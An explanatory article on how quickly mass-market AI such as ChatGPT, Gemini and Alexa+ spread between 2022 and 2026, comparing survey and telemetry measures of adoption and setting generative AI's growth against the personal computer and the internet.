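# The adoption of mass-market AI, 2022 to 2026: how quickly it spread and what it changed in everyday life

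## What mass-market AI is and how it reached the public

Mass-market AI means AI products that the general public can use without training or special equipment, such as chatbots, voice assistants and image or video generators. Most now use generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. People had already used other kinds of AI for years in spam filters, translation and route-finding, mostly without noticing. Large-scale direct use began with ChatGPT, a chatbot that the San Francisco company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google had each reported at least a billion users.

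### What a language model does

A chatbot is a program that people use by typing or talking to it. It uses a language model, which predicts text. The model splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Peru is", nearly all the probability falls on "Lima". The program picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the calculation again. A long answer takes hundreds of these steps.

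The probabilities come from training. A computer goes through an enormous body of text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the original text. To predict well across that much text, a model has to learn a good deal of grammar, fact and style. This basic procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, so a chatbot can produce a false statement as fluently as a correct one. Web search, which OpenAI and its rivals added later, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

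A model with only this training continues text rather than answering questions. If a user types a question, it may produce four more, as though continuing a quiz. OpenAI had offered such a model, GPT-3, since 2020. Its users were mostly programmers, who learned to write a request as the opening of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted.

ChatGPT removed the need for that skill. OpenAI had trained the model further, using example answers written by people and people's ratings of the model's own answers, until it responded sensibly to plain requests. The company then put it on a free web page with a text box. With each message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, so a user who dislikes an answer can type "shorter" or "explain that to a child" and get a new version. There are no commands to learn, and users can simply reword a question that was unclear.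 Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, credits ChatGPT with bringing language models into the mainstream in 2022 and 2023. The underlying technology was already more than two years old by then, and most of what was new to the public was the further training and the chat window.

### The products, 2011 to 2026

People were already talking to machines before 2022. Apple put its assistant Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon introduced the Echo, a speaker with the assistant Alexa built in, in November 2014. Both assistants handled a limited range of requests that engineers had prepared for, such as timers, music and the weather.

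Generative AI first reached a wide public through programs that turn written descriptions into images. Three opened to the public in 2022: Midjourney in July, Stable Diffusion (free to download) in August, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which dropped its waiting list in September. ChatGPT followed at the end of November. It reached 100 million users within about two months, according to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a review of the evidence on adoption up to mid-2025 by the research group Epoch AI.

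Competitors arrived quickly. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot that used an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. Google opened Bard, later renamed Gemini, in March, and the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude the same month. In August, the Chinese search company Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public.

In May 2024 Google introduced AI search summaries, which it calls AI Overviews, to the public in the United States. These are AI-written answers that appear above the links on a results page. A more conversational version, AI Mode, went global in October 2025, and by July 2026 Google had merged the two into a single search experience, as chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

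Video generators reached the public later than image generators. OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers in December 2024, and Google's Veo 3 added sound in May 2025. By October 2025 OpenAI was also offering software developers Sora 2, which makes video and audio together, as McGuinness noted in *OpenAI Dev Day*. Google released Omni in May 2026, with video as its first type of output, and Pichai said the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had since risen 40%. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, messages about making, analysing or finding media grew to 7.8% of all ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), a release of the company's usage records by country.

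Companies were also updating their older voice assistants. Amazon (2025) announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that runs on language models, on 26 February 2025. By July 2026 it was available to every customer in the United States and Canada, and eight more countries had early access. It costs $19.99 a month on its own and nothing extra for Amazon Prime members. People can also use it as a chatbot on a phone or in a web browser. Amazon counts more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide, but that figure doesn't show how many people use Alexa+.

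Most consumer AI products of late 2026 are agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Scribner's *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (2026) described Dots, an always-on assistant that OpenAI unveiled on 29 September. Users connect it to other apps and leave it working in the background. It competes with Meta's Muse app. On the same day, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Space, a shared workspace for people and agents. Google already had Gemini Spark, a personal agent inside the Gemini app, and plans to bring agents into Search next.

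It is less clear how far the public has followed. OpenAI presents its records as evidence that people are moving from asking ChatGPT questions to having it do things. People are indeed more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have it produce something or carry out a task, but outside work, asking for information or an explanation is still the largest category of use. The records run only to June 2026, before Dots existed, and cover accounts that individuals generally manage themselves.

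### Three ways of meeting AI

Some people choose an AI product by opening ChatGPT, installing the Gemini app or paying for Midjourney. This usually leaves a record, such as an account, a download or a subscription. The user numbers that companies announce for their chatbots count people who chose the product this way.

Built-in AI is part of a product people already use, so they encounter it without looking for it. AI Overviews are the largest example, with over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to a Google figure reported in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is more than double any figure for a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of use because it may well include people who scroll past the summary. Other built-in features require at least a tap. Ask YouTube, which answers questions about the video on the screen, had more than 140 million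 users in June 2026, according to Pichai, a small fraction of YouTube's audience.

Finally, people come across AI-made material without using an AI tool themselves, such as pictures in social media feeds, voices in advertisements, product descriptions, and images presented as news photographs. One person with a video generator can reach a million viewers, many of whom never find out that the video was AI-made. Company user counts don't include this kind of contact, and surveys can only record what people think they saw.

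The line between AI that people choose and AI that comes in products they already use is not always clear. An Echo owner who accepts the upgrade to Alexa+ has chosen the AI, but in a product bought years earlier for other reasons. AI Mode began as an option that searchers selected and is now part of one search page. Even so, the distinction explains much of the confusion over how many people "use AI", because someone who reads an AI-written paragraph every morning can truthfully tell a pollster that they have never used it.

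### Adoption, breadth and depth

An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that uses a technology within a stated period. Both conditions matter, and leaving one out can change the result several times over. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT's weekly users came to 30% of the US population about two and a half years after its release. Its estimate for daily users, in March 2025, was 7.4%. These describe the same product in the same country at nearly the same time. (Both are rough. Epoch AI took OpenAI's worldwide totals and assumed that Americans' share of users matched their share of visits to the website.)

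Breadth of use, which economists call the extensive margin, is the number of people who use a technology at all. Depth of use, or the intensive margin, is how often each of them uses it and for how many purposes. Either can change without the other. If everyone in a country tries a chatbot once, use is broad but has almost no depth. A profession whose members rely on one all day may add very little to the national count of users.

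Depth of use is harder to observe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the volume of tokens across the company's systems had grown 50-fold in about a year. The number of ChatGPT users had grown perhaps two and a half to three times, so Epoch AI estimated that volume per user might have risen as much as 20-fold. But the total probably included businesses running OpenAI's models inside their own software, and longer answers would raise it even if people's habits stayed the same. In Pew Research Center surveys, how often people said they interacted with AI changed very little between 2022 and 2024. Epoch AI still guessed that individual use had grown substantially, but acknowledged that the evidence was hard to interpret.

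Payment is another rough sign. In April 2025 about one ChatGPT user in twenty had a paid subscription. In December 2026 DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, gave more than 100 million paying users out of 1.2 billion, or about one in twelve. The later figure may include business subscriptions that the earlier one left out. Payment also affects which AI a person is using, so two people who both use Gemini may have quite different products. From 9 October 2026 Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the lightest of three models they could use before, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

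### The S-shaped curve

The standard description of how adoption spreads comes from Everett Rogers, an American sociologist whose early research examined which new products Iowa farmers adopted. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), Rogers argued that the share of people who have adopted a new product, plotted against time, tends to form an S-shaped curve. It climbs slowly at first, because few people own the product and most others know nobody who can vouch for it. It then climbs fast as each new user becomes an example to others, and levels off when the remaining people have no use for the product, cannot afford it or do not want it. Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards.

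The simplest mathematical version is the logistic curve. If *p* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted a technology, the growth in *p* over a short period is *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *r* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The *p* represents the users others can learn from, and the (1 − *p*) represents the people left to persuade. The product of the two is 0.09 when *p* is 10% or 90%, and 0.25 when *p* is 50%, so growth is nearly three times as fast at the midpoint.

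The early part of an adoption curve looks much the same whether the technology eventually reaches a fifth of the population or all of it, so rapid early growth cannot show where growth will stop. People also tend to draw these curves for technologies that caught on, which creates selection bias. Epoch AI, for instance, fitted its historical trends only to products that had reached at least 70% of US households, and acknowledged the bias.

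Rogers's model fits built-in AI badly because it describes people who hear about something, weigh it up and decide whether to adopt it. When Google adds an AI summary to its results page, hundreds of millions of people can see it within weeks without choosing to, so there is no slow start. The S-curve therefore describes the adoption of products people choose, and the deliberate use of built-in features, better than it describes exposure in general.

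### The scale in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion. Altman gave the same figure that day for ChatGPT itself, as Rocha (2026) reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. The two counts may cover different products. When OpenAI announced its first billion active users on 31 July, the total included ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its workplace product, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. The difference is probably small because ChatGPT is by far the largest of the three.

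Double counting is a more serious worry. OpenAI acknowledges in a study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) raised this point against the 1.2 billion figure. If all 1.2 billion users were different people, they would be about one in seven people on Earth, but the real share is likely to be somewhat lower.

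Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Neither its earnings release nor Xinhua's report, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), gave the period over which users were counted, but Rijo pointed out that the accompanying presentation gave the figure as monthly users. Alphabet published no daily figure. Google's total includes anyone who opened the app once in a month, while OpenAI's includes only people who were active within seven days. The two totals can't be added to find how many people use a chatbot, because anyone who uses both products would be counted twice.

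## How adoption is measured and why the figures disagree

Four measurements of how many Americans use AI, made in the first half of 2026, ranged from 31% to 65%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives an adoption rate of 61.8% among working-age adults, based on the Real-Time Population Survey, an online labour market survey. Edison Research found that 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the previous week, according to PPC Land (2026). The lowest figure, 31.3%, comes from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), which uses activity records from Windows computers instead of survey answers.

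| Measure | Result | Ages | Date in 2026 | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew survey | 49% | 18 and over | 17–23 February | Saying yes to "Do you ever use" an AI chatbot |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 61.8% | 18 to 64 | Second quarter | Using generative AI, at work or outside it |
| Edison survey | 65% | 18 and over | 14–18 May | Using any AI platform on a list in the past week |
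| Microsoft estimate | 31.3% | 15 to 64 | First quarter | Visiting any of 19 AI sites or apps |

### Age and timing

Pew's figure is almost 13 points below the Real-Time Population Survey's. About half of the gap arises because Pew includes people aged 65 and over, roughly three-quarters of whom never use a chatbot. They make up a little over a fifth of American adults, so leaving them out would raise Pew's 49% to about 56%. Use of ChatGPT alone falls just as steeply with age, from 61% of adults under 30 to 19% of those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

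Timing accounts for much of the remaining difference. Pew did its interviews in February, and the Real-Time Population Survey's figure for the first quarter was 57.9%. The two surveys are only about two points apart for the same ages at about the same time. The match may be partly luck, since the surveys use different recruitment methods and questions, but it is decent evidence that somewhat more than half of working-age Americans were using these tools in early 2026.

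Age doesn't explain the other two figures. Edison's is the highest even though it includes older people, and Microsoft's is the lowest even though it leaves them out.

### The question and the period

Pew's 49% includes people who open a chatbot only every few months, because the question "Do you ever use" has no time limit. Pew then asked users how often they used one. Of all adults, 34% said several times a week or more, and 15% said less often. People who use a chatbot once a week belong in the second group, so the share of adults who use one at least weekly must lie between 34% and 49%.

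Edison asks about use in the past week, while Pew asks whether people ever use a chatbot, so Edison's figure should be lower if both surveys measure the same thing. Yet Edison's February wave found 52%, which is higher than Pew's figure, and sampling error could explain only a small excess. Both surveys covered all adults, used panels recruited mainly through randomly chosen addresses, and took place within two weeks of each other. The most likely explanation is that respondents were thinking of different products.

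The Real-Time Population Survey asks workers whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and counts anyone who answers yes to either question as a user. Asking both questions probably identifies a few users whom a single general question would miss, such as a clerk who thinks of Copilot as office software.

Survey results also differ on how often people use AI. Half of the chatbot users Pew surveyed said they used one at least about once a day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* (2026), which tracks several surveys, reports that only a quarter of generative AI users used the tools daily, although nearly 90% used them every week. "About once a day" is a looser standard than "every day", which may explain some of the difference.

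### What people count as AI

Pew asked about "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". The Real-Time Population Survey also covers AI for making images, audio and video, and gave the image generator Midjourney as an example, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. The difference probably matters little, because few people are likely to use an image generator and never a chatbot.

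Edison's method matters more, because Edison asks about each platform by name. People who wouldn't say they use chatbots may recognise Gemini from their phone or from a Google search. The results for individual products fit this explanation. In February, 36% of Edison's respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week, below the 44% who told Pew that they ever use it. For Gemini, Edison's weekly figure of 25% was slightly above Pew's 24% for any use. People mostly have to seek out ChatGPT, whereas Google has put Gemini into products they already had. PPC Land similarly pointed out that someone who opens Gemini once from a search result may report weekly use.

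One remedy is to also ask people how they reached the AI service. Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity all come bundled with other services, and in the March wave of *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Epoch AI asked people who said they had used any of them how they had reached it.

Pew asked separately about AI search summaries. 60% of adults said they read them, and another 10% weren't sure. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read AI-written answers without using a chatbot. Counting everyone who reads the summaries as a user would raise Pew's adoption rate to at least 60%, and possibly well above that.

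Figures about work also depend on the unit being counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, and about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. TechInformed explained that the third figure, 78%, was the share of the labour force employed at firms that had adopted AI. An adopting company with 10,000 employees counts once in the first figure and 10,000 times in the third, even if most of its staff have never used the software.

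### Who ends up in the sample

Pew posts invitations to randomly chosen addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. This gives nearly every household a chance of selection, but most people decline or drop out later. In February, 87% of the panel members Pew approached took part, but they represent only 3% of the people it originally tried to recruit. Pew corrects for this by giving more weight to the answers of under-represented groups, adjusting for characteristics that include how often people use the internet. The stated margin of error, 1.6 points either way, covers only chance variation in who is selected, not errors from question wording or from refusals that the weights fail to correct.

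The Real-Time Population Survey draws on volunteers. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that they order the sample from Qualtrics, a survey company whose panel of about 15 million members is not random. They set targets for age, sex, education, income and other traits, then weight the answers to match the government's monthly labour force survey, including its mix of occupations. Earnings in the weighted sample closely match the official distribution. But the weights do not account for time spent online, and people who fill in internet surveys for rewards may well spend more time online than other people.

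Volunteer panels can greatly overstate chatbot use, as two British studies show. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. The sample matched the population by age, gender and region, and 92.7% had used a chatbot. A study by the polling company Ipsos for the BBC, published two months later, put the figure at 58%. About 68% of the Prolific sample used a chatbot weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos study.

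Differences in wording may contribute, but the makeup of the Prolific sample is reason enough to doubt its overall rate. About 59% of respondents had a degree, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. Prolific also fills its places first come, first served, which favours people who are online a lot. Enock and Margetts acknowledged that their overall rate is unlikely to represent the country and presented the survey as evidence of how users behave, a purpose it suits much better.

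The Real-Time Population Survey seems to avoid the worst of this, since its results are close to Pew's when age and date match. But the Federal Reserve's household survey found in October 2025 that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure was 41% a month later, and Pew's was 38% of employed adults in February. The Fed's staff note lists possible reasons for such gaps, including social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a person look good. This bias could raise or lower reported AI use, since some workers want to seem up to date and others don't want their employer to know they use it.

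### Under-reporting and broken trends

People may also under-report their use of AI because they want to finish the survey sooner. The Real-Time Population Survey originally asked whether respondents had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who had whether they used it. In August 2025 Bick and colleagues tested this order by randomly assigning respondents to one of two versions. In the original version, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI. The other version asked everyone about use first and let non-users give "haven't heard of it" as their reason. In that version, 88.4% had heard of it. The share of users among people who had heard of it was about the same in both versions, so the original order had missed some users as well as non-users. The economists suspect that some people said "no" because they guessed it would spare them further questions.

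The survey's first published result for August 2024 was 39%, but the current series gives 44.6% for the same quarter. Bick and colleagues reweighted the 2024 answers to correct for the question order, which raised reported use by five or six points. Comparing the original 39% with the 61.8% for 2026 gives a rise of 22 points, whereas the consistent series shows 17.

The correction assumes that the old order had the same effect in 2024 as in the 2025 test. Under the old order, almost the same share of people said they had heard of generative AI in both years (79.4% and 79.6%), which supports the assumption. Real awareness would probably have risen during a year of constant publicity, so the lack of change also suggests that the question was measuring impatience as well as knowledge.

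Pew's series has a similar break. In August 2024, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots "Have you ever used" one, and those who said yes made up 33% of all adults. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one, and 49% said yes. The new wording should lower the figure by leaving out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. Dropping the awareness question should raise it, perhaps by five points if the other survey's experiment is a guide. The two changes may roughly cancel out, but nobody has measured their combined effect, so the 16-point rise is only approximate.

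AI use has clearly grown. Pew has asked people how often they interact with AI of any kind, using the same wording each time. The share answering "several times a day" or more rose from 27% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and 36% in February 2026.

### Edison's 13-point jump

SSRS's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reported that weekly AI use rose from 52% in February to 65% in May, and said it was hard to think of a media technology that had grown so fast. Chance alone can't explain a 13-point rise, because each wave had about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points, which gives a margin of about five points for the difference between them.

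However, Edison added Meta AI to its list of platforms on 10 March, after the February wave, and 14% of adults said in May that they had used it in the past week. Most of them probably used something else on the list too, so the addition may have raised the total by only a point or two, but Edison hasn't published the overlap. Gemini rose the most, from 25% to 38%, and it is the product with which respondents are most likely to confuse choosing an AI tool with coming across one. ChatGPT, which was on the list both times and is harder to use by accident, rose seven points.

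Over roughly the same months, the share of people using generative AI in the Real-Time Population Survey rose by four percentage points. The survey excludes people over 64. It also counts anyone who uses generative AI, however often, so its figure wouldn't rise when occasional users became weekly ones. But if nearly 90% of users were already weekly users, as the Stanford tracker reports, few occasional users could have made that change.

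Weekly use very likely rose that spring, though by less than 13 points if "use" means deliberately opening an AI product. Edison runs the survey twice a month and sells the full results to subscribers. A steady rise across the surveys between February and May would be stronger evidence for the jump than the results from those two months alone.

### How Microsoft turns computer records into a percentage

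Microsoft's figure doesn't depend on people's memory or the wording of survey questions, but it does depend on a long chain of assumptions. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation.

Microsoft's estimate starts with diagnostic data from Windows computers and tablets whose owners have agreed to share it, including records of visits to 19 AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Midjourney. Microsoft excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in the month, then calculates what share of the rest used at least one of the services. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the 90 minutes cover all recorded activity, not just AI use, and that a single visit to an AI site is enough to count. The threshold removes people who barely use their computers, which raises the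 percentage.

Microsoft then adjusts the figures for countries where unusually few people share their data, blending each country's own figure with the world average. If a country's sharing rate is half the global rate, its result is half its own figure and half the world average. This makes the estimate more stable but hides some of the country's difference from the average, particularly in parts of Europe where most users opt out.

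Microsoft then adjusts for people without a computer. It estimates the total number of computers and tablets by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows's market share, then divides that total by the working-age population. It converts the result to a score from 0.1, for the country with the fewest devices per person, to 1, for the countries with the most, and multiplies the share of AI users by this score. The score in effect ranks countries by how well equipped they are, and only loosely tracks the proportion of people who own a computer. Microsoft's 2026 description also lists internet access among its adjustments.

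The last step adds phones, which the records don't cover. Microsoft assumes that the balance between phones and computers is the same for AI as for web traffic in general. If 20% of a country's working-age people use AI on a computer, and phones carry three-quarters as much web traffic as computers do, the estimate for phones is 15%. Some people use AI on both, so Microsoft subtracts an overlap of 3% (20% of 15%) and arrives at 32%. Multiplying the shares is accurate only if the two habits are unrelated. Misra and colleagues accept that people who use AI on one device are more likely to use it on another, which would make the total slightly too high.

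A larger error probably makes the estimate too low. The method undercounts AI users if phones account for a larger share of AI use than of web use in general. Chatbot apps are popular, and people downloaded ChatGPT's 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. The list of 19 services also omits AI search summaries and voice assistants such as Alexa.

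In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's estimate of US adoption was 31.3%, compared with 57.9% in the Real-Time Population Survey. The two measures cover nearly the same age range and both count light users, so neither age nor frequency of use can explain the 27-point gap. Pew's randomly recruited panel supports the higher figure, so Microsoft's estimate is probably well below the true US level. It is more useful for comparing the 147 economies it covers with one method, and for noticing sudden changes, such as the surge in China after DeepSeek launched its new chatbot model in January 2025.

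### What a company's user count can show

OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users and Google's figure of a billion monthly users come from the companies' own systems. They don't depend on what people remember or on who agrees to answer a survey, and they cover the whole world. They are the best figures available for following one product over time, provided the company keeps the same definition of a user.

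Weekly user counts are a poor guide to how many people in a particular country use AI, which is why Epoch AI had to estimate the American share from website visits. They also don't measure how heavily people use a product or how many stop using it. Even when the total stays level, many of the people counted may change from week to week, as some try the product and leave.

Outside firms publish their own estimates, which have different gaps. SimilarWeb's traffic figures cover chatbot websites but not apps, as Epoch AI pointed out, so a product can appear to be slowing down when its users have only switched to its phone app. Surveys can overcount users, because some people carelessly tick names they recognize on a list. For its October 2026 poll, Epoch AI added a made-up AI service to the list, and the polling company removed everyone who claimed to have used it.

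| Question | Most suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What share of a country's people use AI at all? | A survey of a random sample that asks everyone about use | Misses built-in AI that people don't notice |
| How many use it in a given week? | A survey that names the products and the period | Mixes deliberate use with chance encounters |
| Is use growing? | One survey with the same wording and product list each time | Small changes may be sampling error |
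| How do countries compare? | Microsoft's estimate | Infers phone use and probably sets the US level too low |
| Is a particular product growing worldwide? | The company's own user count | Counts accounts or devices, some belonging to the same person |
| What do users do with AI? | Usage records, or a volunteer panel | A volunteer panel greatly overstates how many people use AI |

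## How fast it spread, compared with the computer and the internet

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. In the United States, the share of working-age adults who use generative AI passed 60% about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took about seven years to reach that share, counting from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995.

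### ChatGPT's growth

Altman gave the first two figures together at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Both count weekly ChatGPT users. The 100 million users that ChatGPT reached within two months of its release were monthly users, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

OpenAI also gave figures in between. Bick and colleagues cite more than 300 million for December 2024, and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* lists two more from 2025.

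| Date | Weekly users | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | ChatGPT |
| December 2024 | Over 300 million | ChatGPT |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | 700 million | ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million | ChatGPT |
| Late February 2026 | Over 900 million | ChatGPT |
| End of July 2026 | Over 1 billion | All OpenAI products |
| End of September 2026 | 1.2 billion | ChatGPT or all products, depending on the report |

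Doubling time is a convenient way to compare growth over different periods. ChatGPT grew from 100 million to 800 million users, which is three doublings, in 23 months, so its user count doubled about every 8 months. Growing from 800 million to 1.2 billion, which is 0.58 of a doubling, took almost 12 months. At that pace, a full doubling takes about 20 months.

Growth in the second period was uneven. ChatGPT took nearly ten months to add its first 200 million users after October 2025, and OpenAI then reported 200 million more within two months. Rounding can't explain much of this jump, because The Information reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was still just short of a billion users. Students returning from their summer holidays or a change in what OpenAI counts may account for some of it. In early December the figure was still about 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying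 Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026), though the company may have repeated its September number. The 20-month doubling time is an average over this uneven growth, so it is a poor guide to any single month.

### Do the counts cover the same things?

Since July 2026, OpenAI's written announcements have counted users of ChatGPT together with those of Codex and its workplace product, ChatGPT Work. *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reported more than a billion users of "our models". In August, the company's announcement of a new chief revenue officer (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the billion users to "our products".

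Excluding ChatGPT Work and Codex makes little difference to ChatGPT's doubling time. Together they had just over 35 million weekly users in September, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). If the 1.2 billion included all of them and none also used ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT alone would have had about 1.165 billion users, and its doubling time since October 2025 would be 22 months instead of 20.

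Visitors who don't log in are a bigger uncertainty. OpenAI identifies them by browser cookies, and Radar Digital pointed out that it is unclear when the company began including them in its public figures. It had probably done so by August 2025, because *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, includes these visitors and gives a total of just over 700 million for the end of July, the same number that OpenAI gave publicly in August. If the company widened its definition between 2023 and August 2025, part of the early growth came from the new definition, the true doubling time before October 2025 was longer than 8 months, and the slowdown was milder than it looks.

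### What the slowdown means

ChatGPT gained about 34 million users per month after October 2025, compared with 30 million before. Growth slowed only in percentage terms, because the total was much larger. That slowdown was almost inevitable. If the number of users had kept doubling every 8 months, it would have reached 2.3 billion by September 2026 and about 7 billion a year later, which is most of the world's population.

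According to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It missed that target by seven months, a delay that CTV News connected with stronger competition. Gemini's monthly users rose from 650 million to a billion over nearly the same year, a doubling time of about 19 months. Even allowing for people who use both products, chatbot use in general may have slowed less than ChatGPT use.

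Individual use may also be growing. OpenAI reports that people send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but it doesn't say whether the comparison excludes people who had quit by then. If it does, some of the increase comes from light users leaving.

### The trend in the United States

The Real-Time Population Survey has the best continuous record for a single country. Bick and colleagues publish a figure for every quarter from the third quarter of 2024.

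| Quarter | Share using generative AI | Users per 100 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, third | 44.6% | 81 |
| 2024, fourth | 46.3% | 86 |
| 2025, first | 48.0% | 92 |
| 2025, second | 51.9% | 108 |
| 2025, third | 54.5% | 120 |
| 2025, fourth | 55.9% | 127 |
| 2026, first | 57.9% | 137 |
| 2026, second | 61.8% | 162 |

Adoption rose in every quarter, by between 1.4 and 3.9 percentage points. The differences between quarters probably mean little. Each 2024 wave had just over 5,000 respondents, and with samples of that size, chance alone can shift a quarterly change by about two points either way. The longer trend is much clearer. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, reported a rise of 10 points in twelve months, and adoption has grown at almost exactly that pace in the three quarters since. This survey shows no sign of the slowdown in ChatGPT's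 worldwide count.

The last column gives the odds of being a user, meaning the number of users divided by the number of non-users. These odds doubled in seven quarters, from 0.81 to 1.62. Odds are a useful measure of speed because they have no upper limit, whereas a country at 62% can't double its adoption rate. If adoption follows a logistic S-curve, the odds that an eventual adopter has already adopted grow by the same factor in every period of equal length.

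### An S-curve at the same pace

As an illustration rather than a forecast, if every working-age American eventually uses generative AI and the odds of adoption keep doubling every seven quarters, the adoption rate would reach 76% in early 2028 and 90% in the second half of 2030. The last tenth would take many more years.

Now suppose that only 75% will ever use it. In Verasight's survey *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026), 22% of adults said that they never use AI tools, so such a limit is conceivable. A curve with that ceiling can start and end at the same two survey results, but it flattens much earlier, reaching 70% in early 2028 and 74% in late 2030. Over the seven quarters of data, the two curves stay within about one point of each other, a difference too small for a survey of this size to detect, so the data so far can't show whether almost everyone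 will end up using AI or a quarter of people never will.

Projecting the curve has another problem. The first version, extended backwards, gives an adoption rate of 29% in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT had been open for a month. The real rate must have been far lower. Adoption therefore grew much faster in the first two years than it has since, so a single S-curve doesn't describe the whole period, and the pace may change again.

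### The personal computer and the internet

To compare generative AI with earlier technologies, Bick and colleagues dated each from its first mass-market product. They report that they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The personal computer (PC) starts with the IBM PC, released in August 1981, which was the first computer to sell more than a million units. The internet starts in April 1995, when the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, shut down its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. Generative AI starts with ChatGPT in November 2022.

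The data on computers come from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly labour force survey. In October 1984 it began asking workers "Do you directly use a computer for your job?", with a similar question about use at home. It repeated these questions at intervals until 2003, and asked about the internet from 2001 to 2009. Bick and colleagues copied the wording for generative AI, so that people in 2024 answered nearly the same question as people in 1984. For the internet's early years they used estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. These estimates are based on subscriber numbers and cover all ages. The two internet series agree closely in the years they overlap.

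| Technology | Early adoption rate | Later adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20% after 3 years | 70% after 22 years |
| Internet | 20% after 2 years | 60% after 7 years |
| Generative AI | 45% after 2 years | 62% after 3½ years |

Generative AI has been well ahead of both the computer and the internet at every stage so far, but it gained nearly all of its lead over the internet in the first two years. Since 2024, it has spread among Americans at about the pace of the internet in the late 1990s. The odds of being a generative AI user have doubled every 21 months. For the internet, the odds doubled about every 23 months between its second and seventh years, as use rose from 20% to 60%. The internet figures are rounded, so the small difference between the two doubling times is not meaningful. For the PC, the odds took nearly six years to double.

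The lead is much smaller at work. In a February 2025 version of the paper, Bick and colleagues estimated that 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs after two years, compared with 25% who used computers after three. They concluded that generative AI had spread at work "as fast as" the PC. They kept that phrase in October 2025, after their correction for question order had raised the overall rate to 45%. In the final version, published in *Management Science* in 2026, they report the same headline percentages but call adoption at work "faster".

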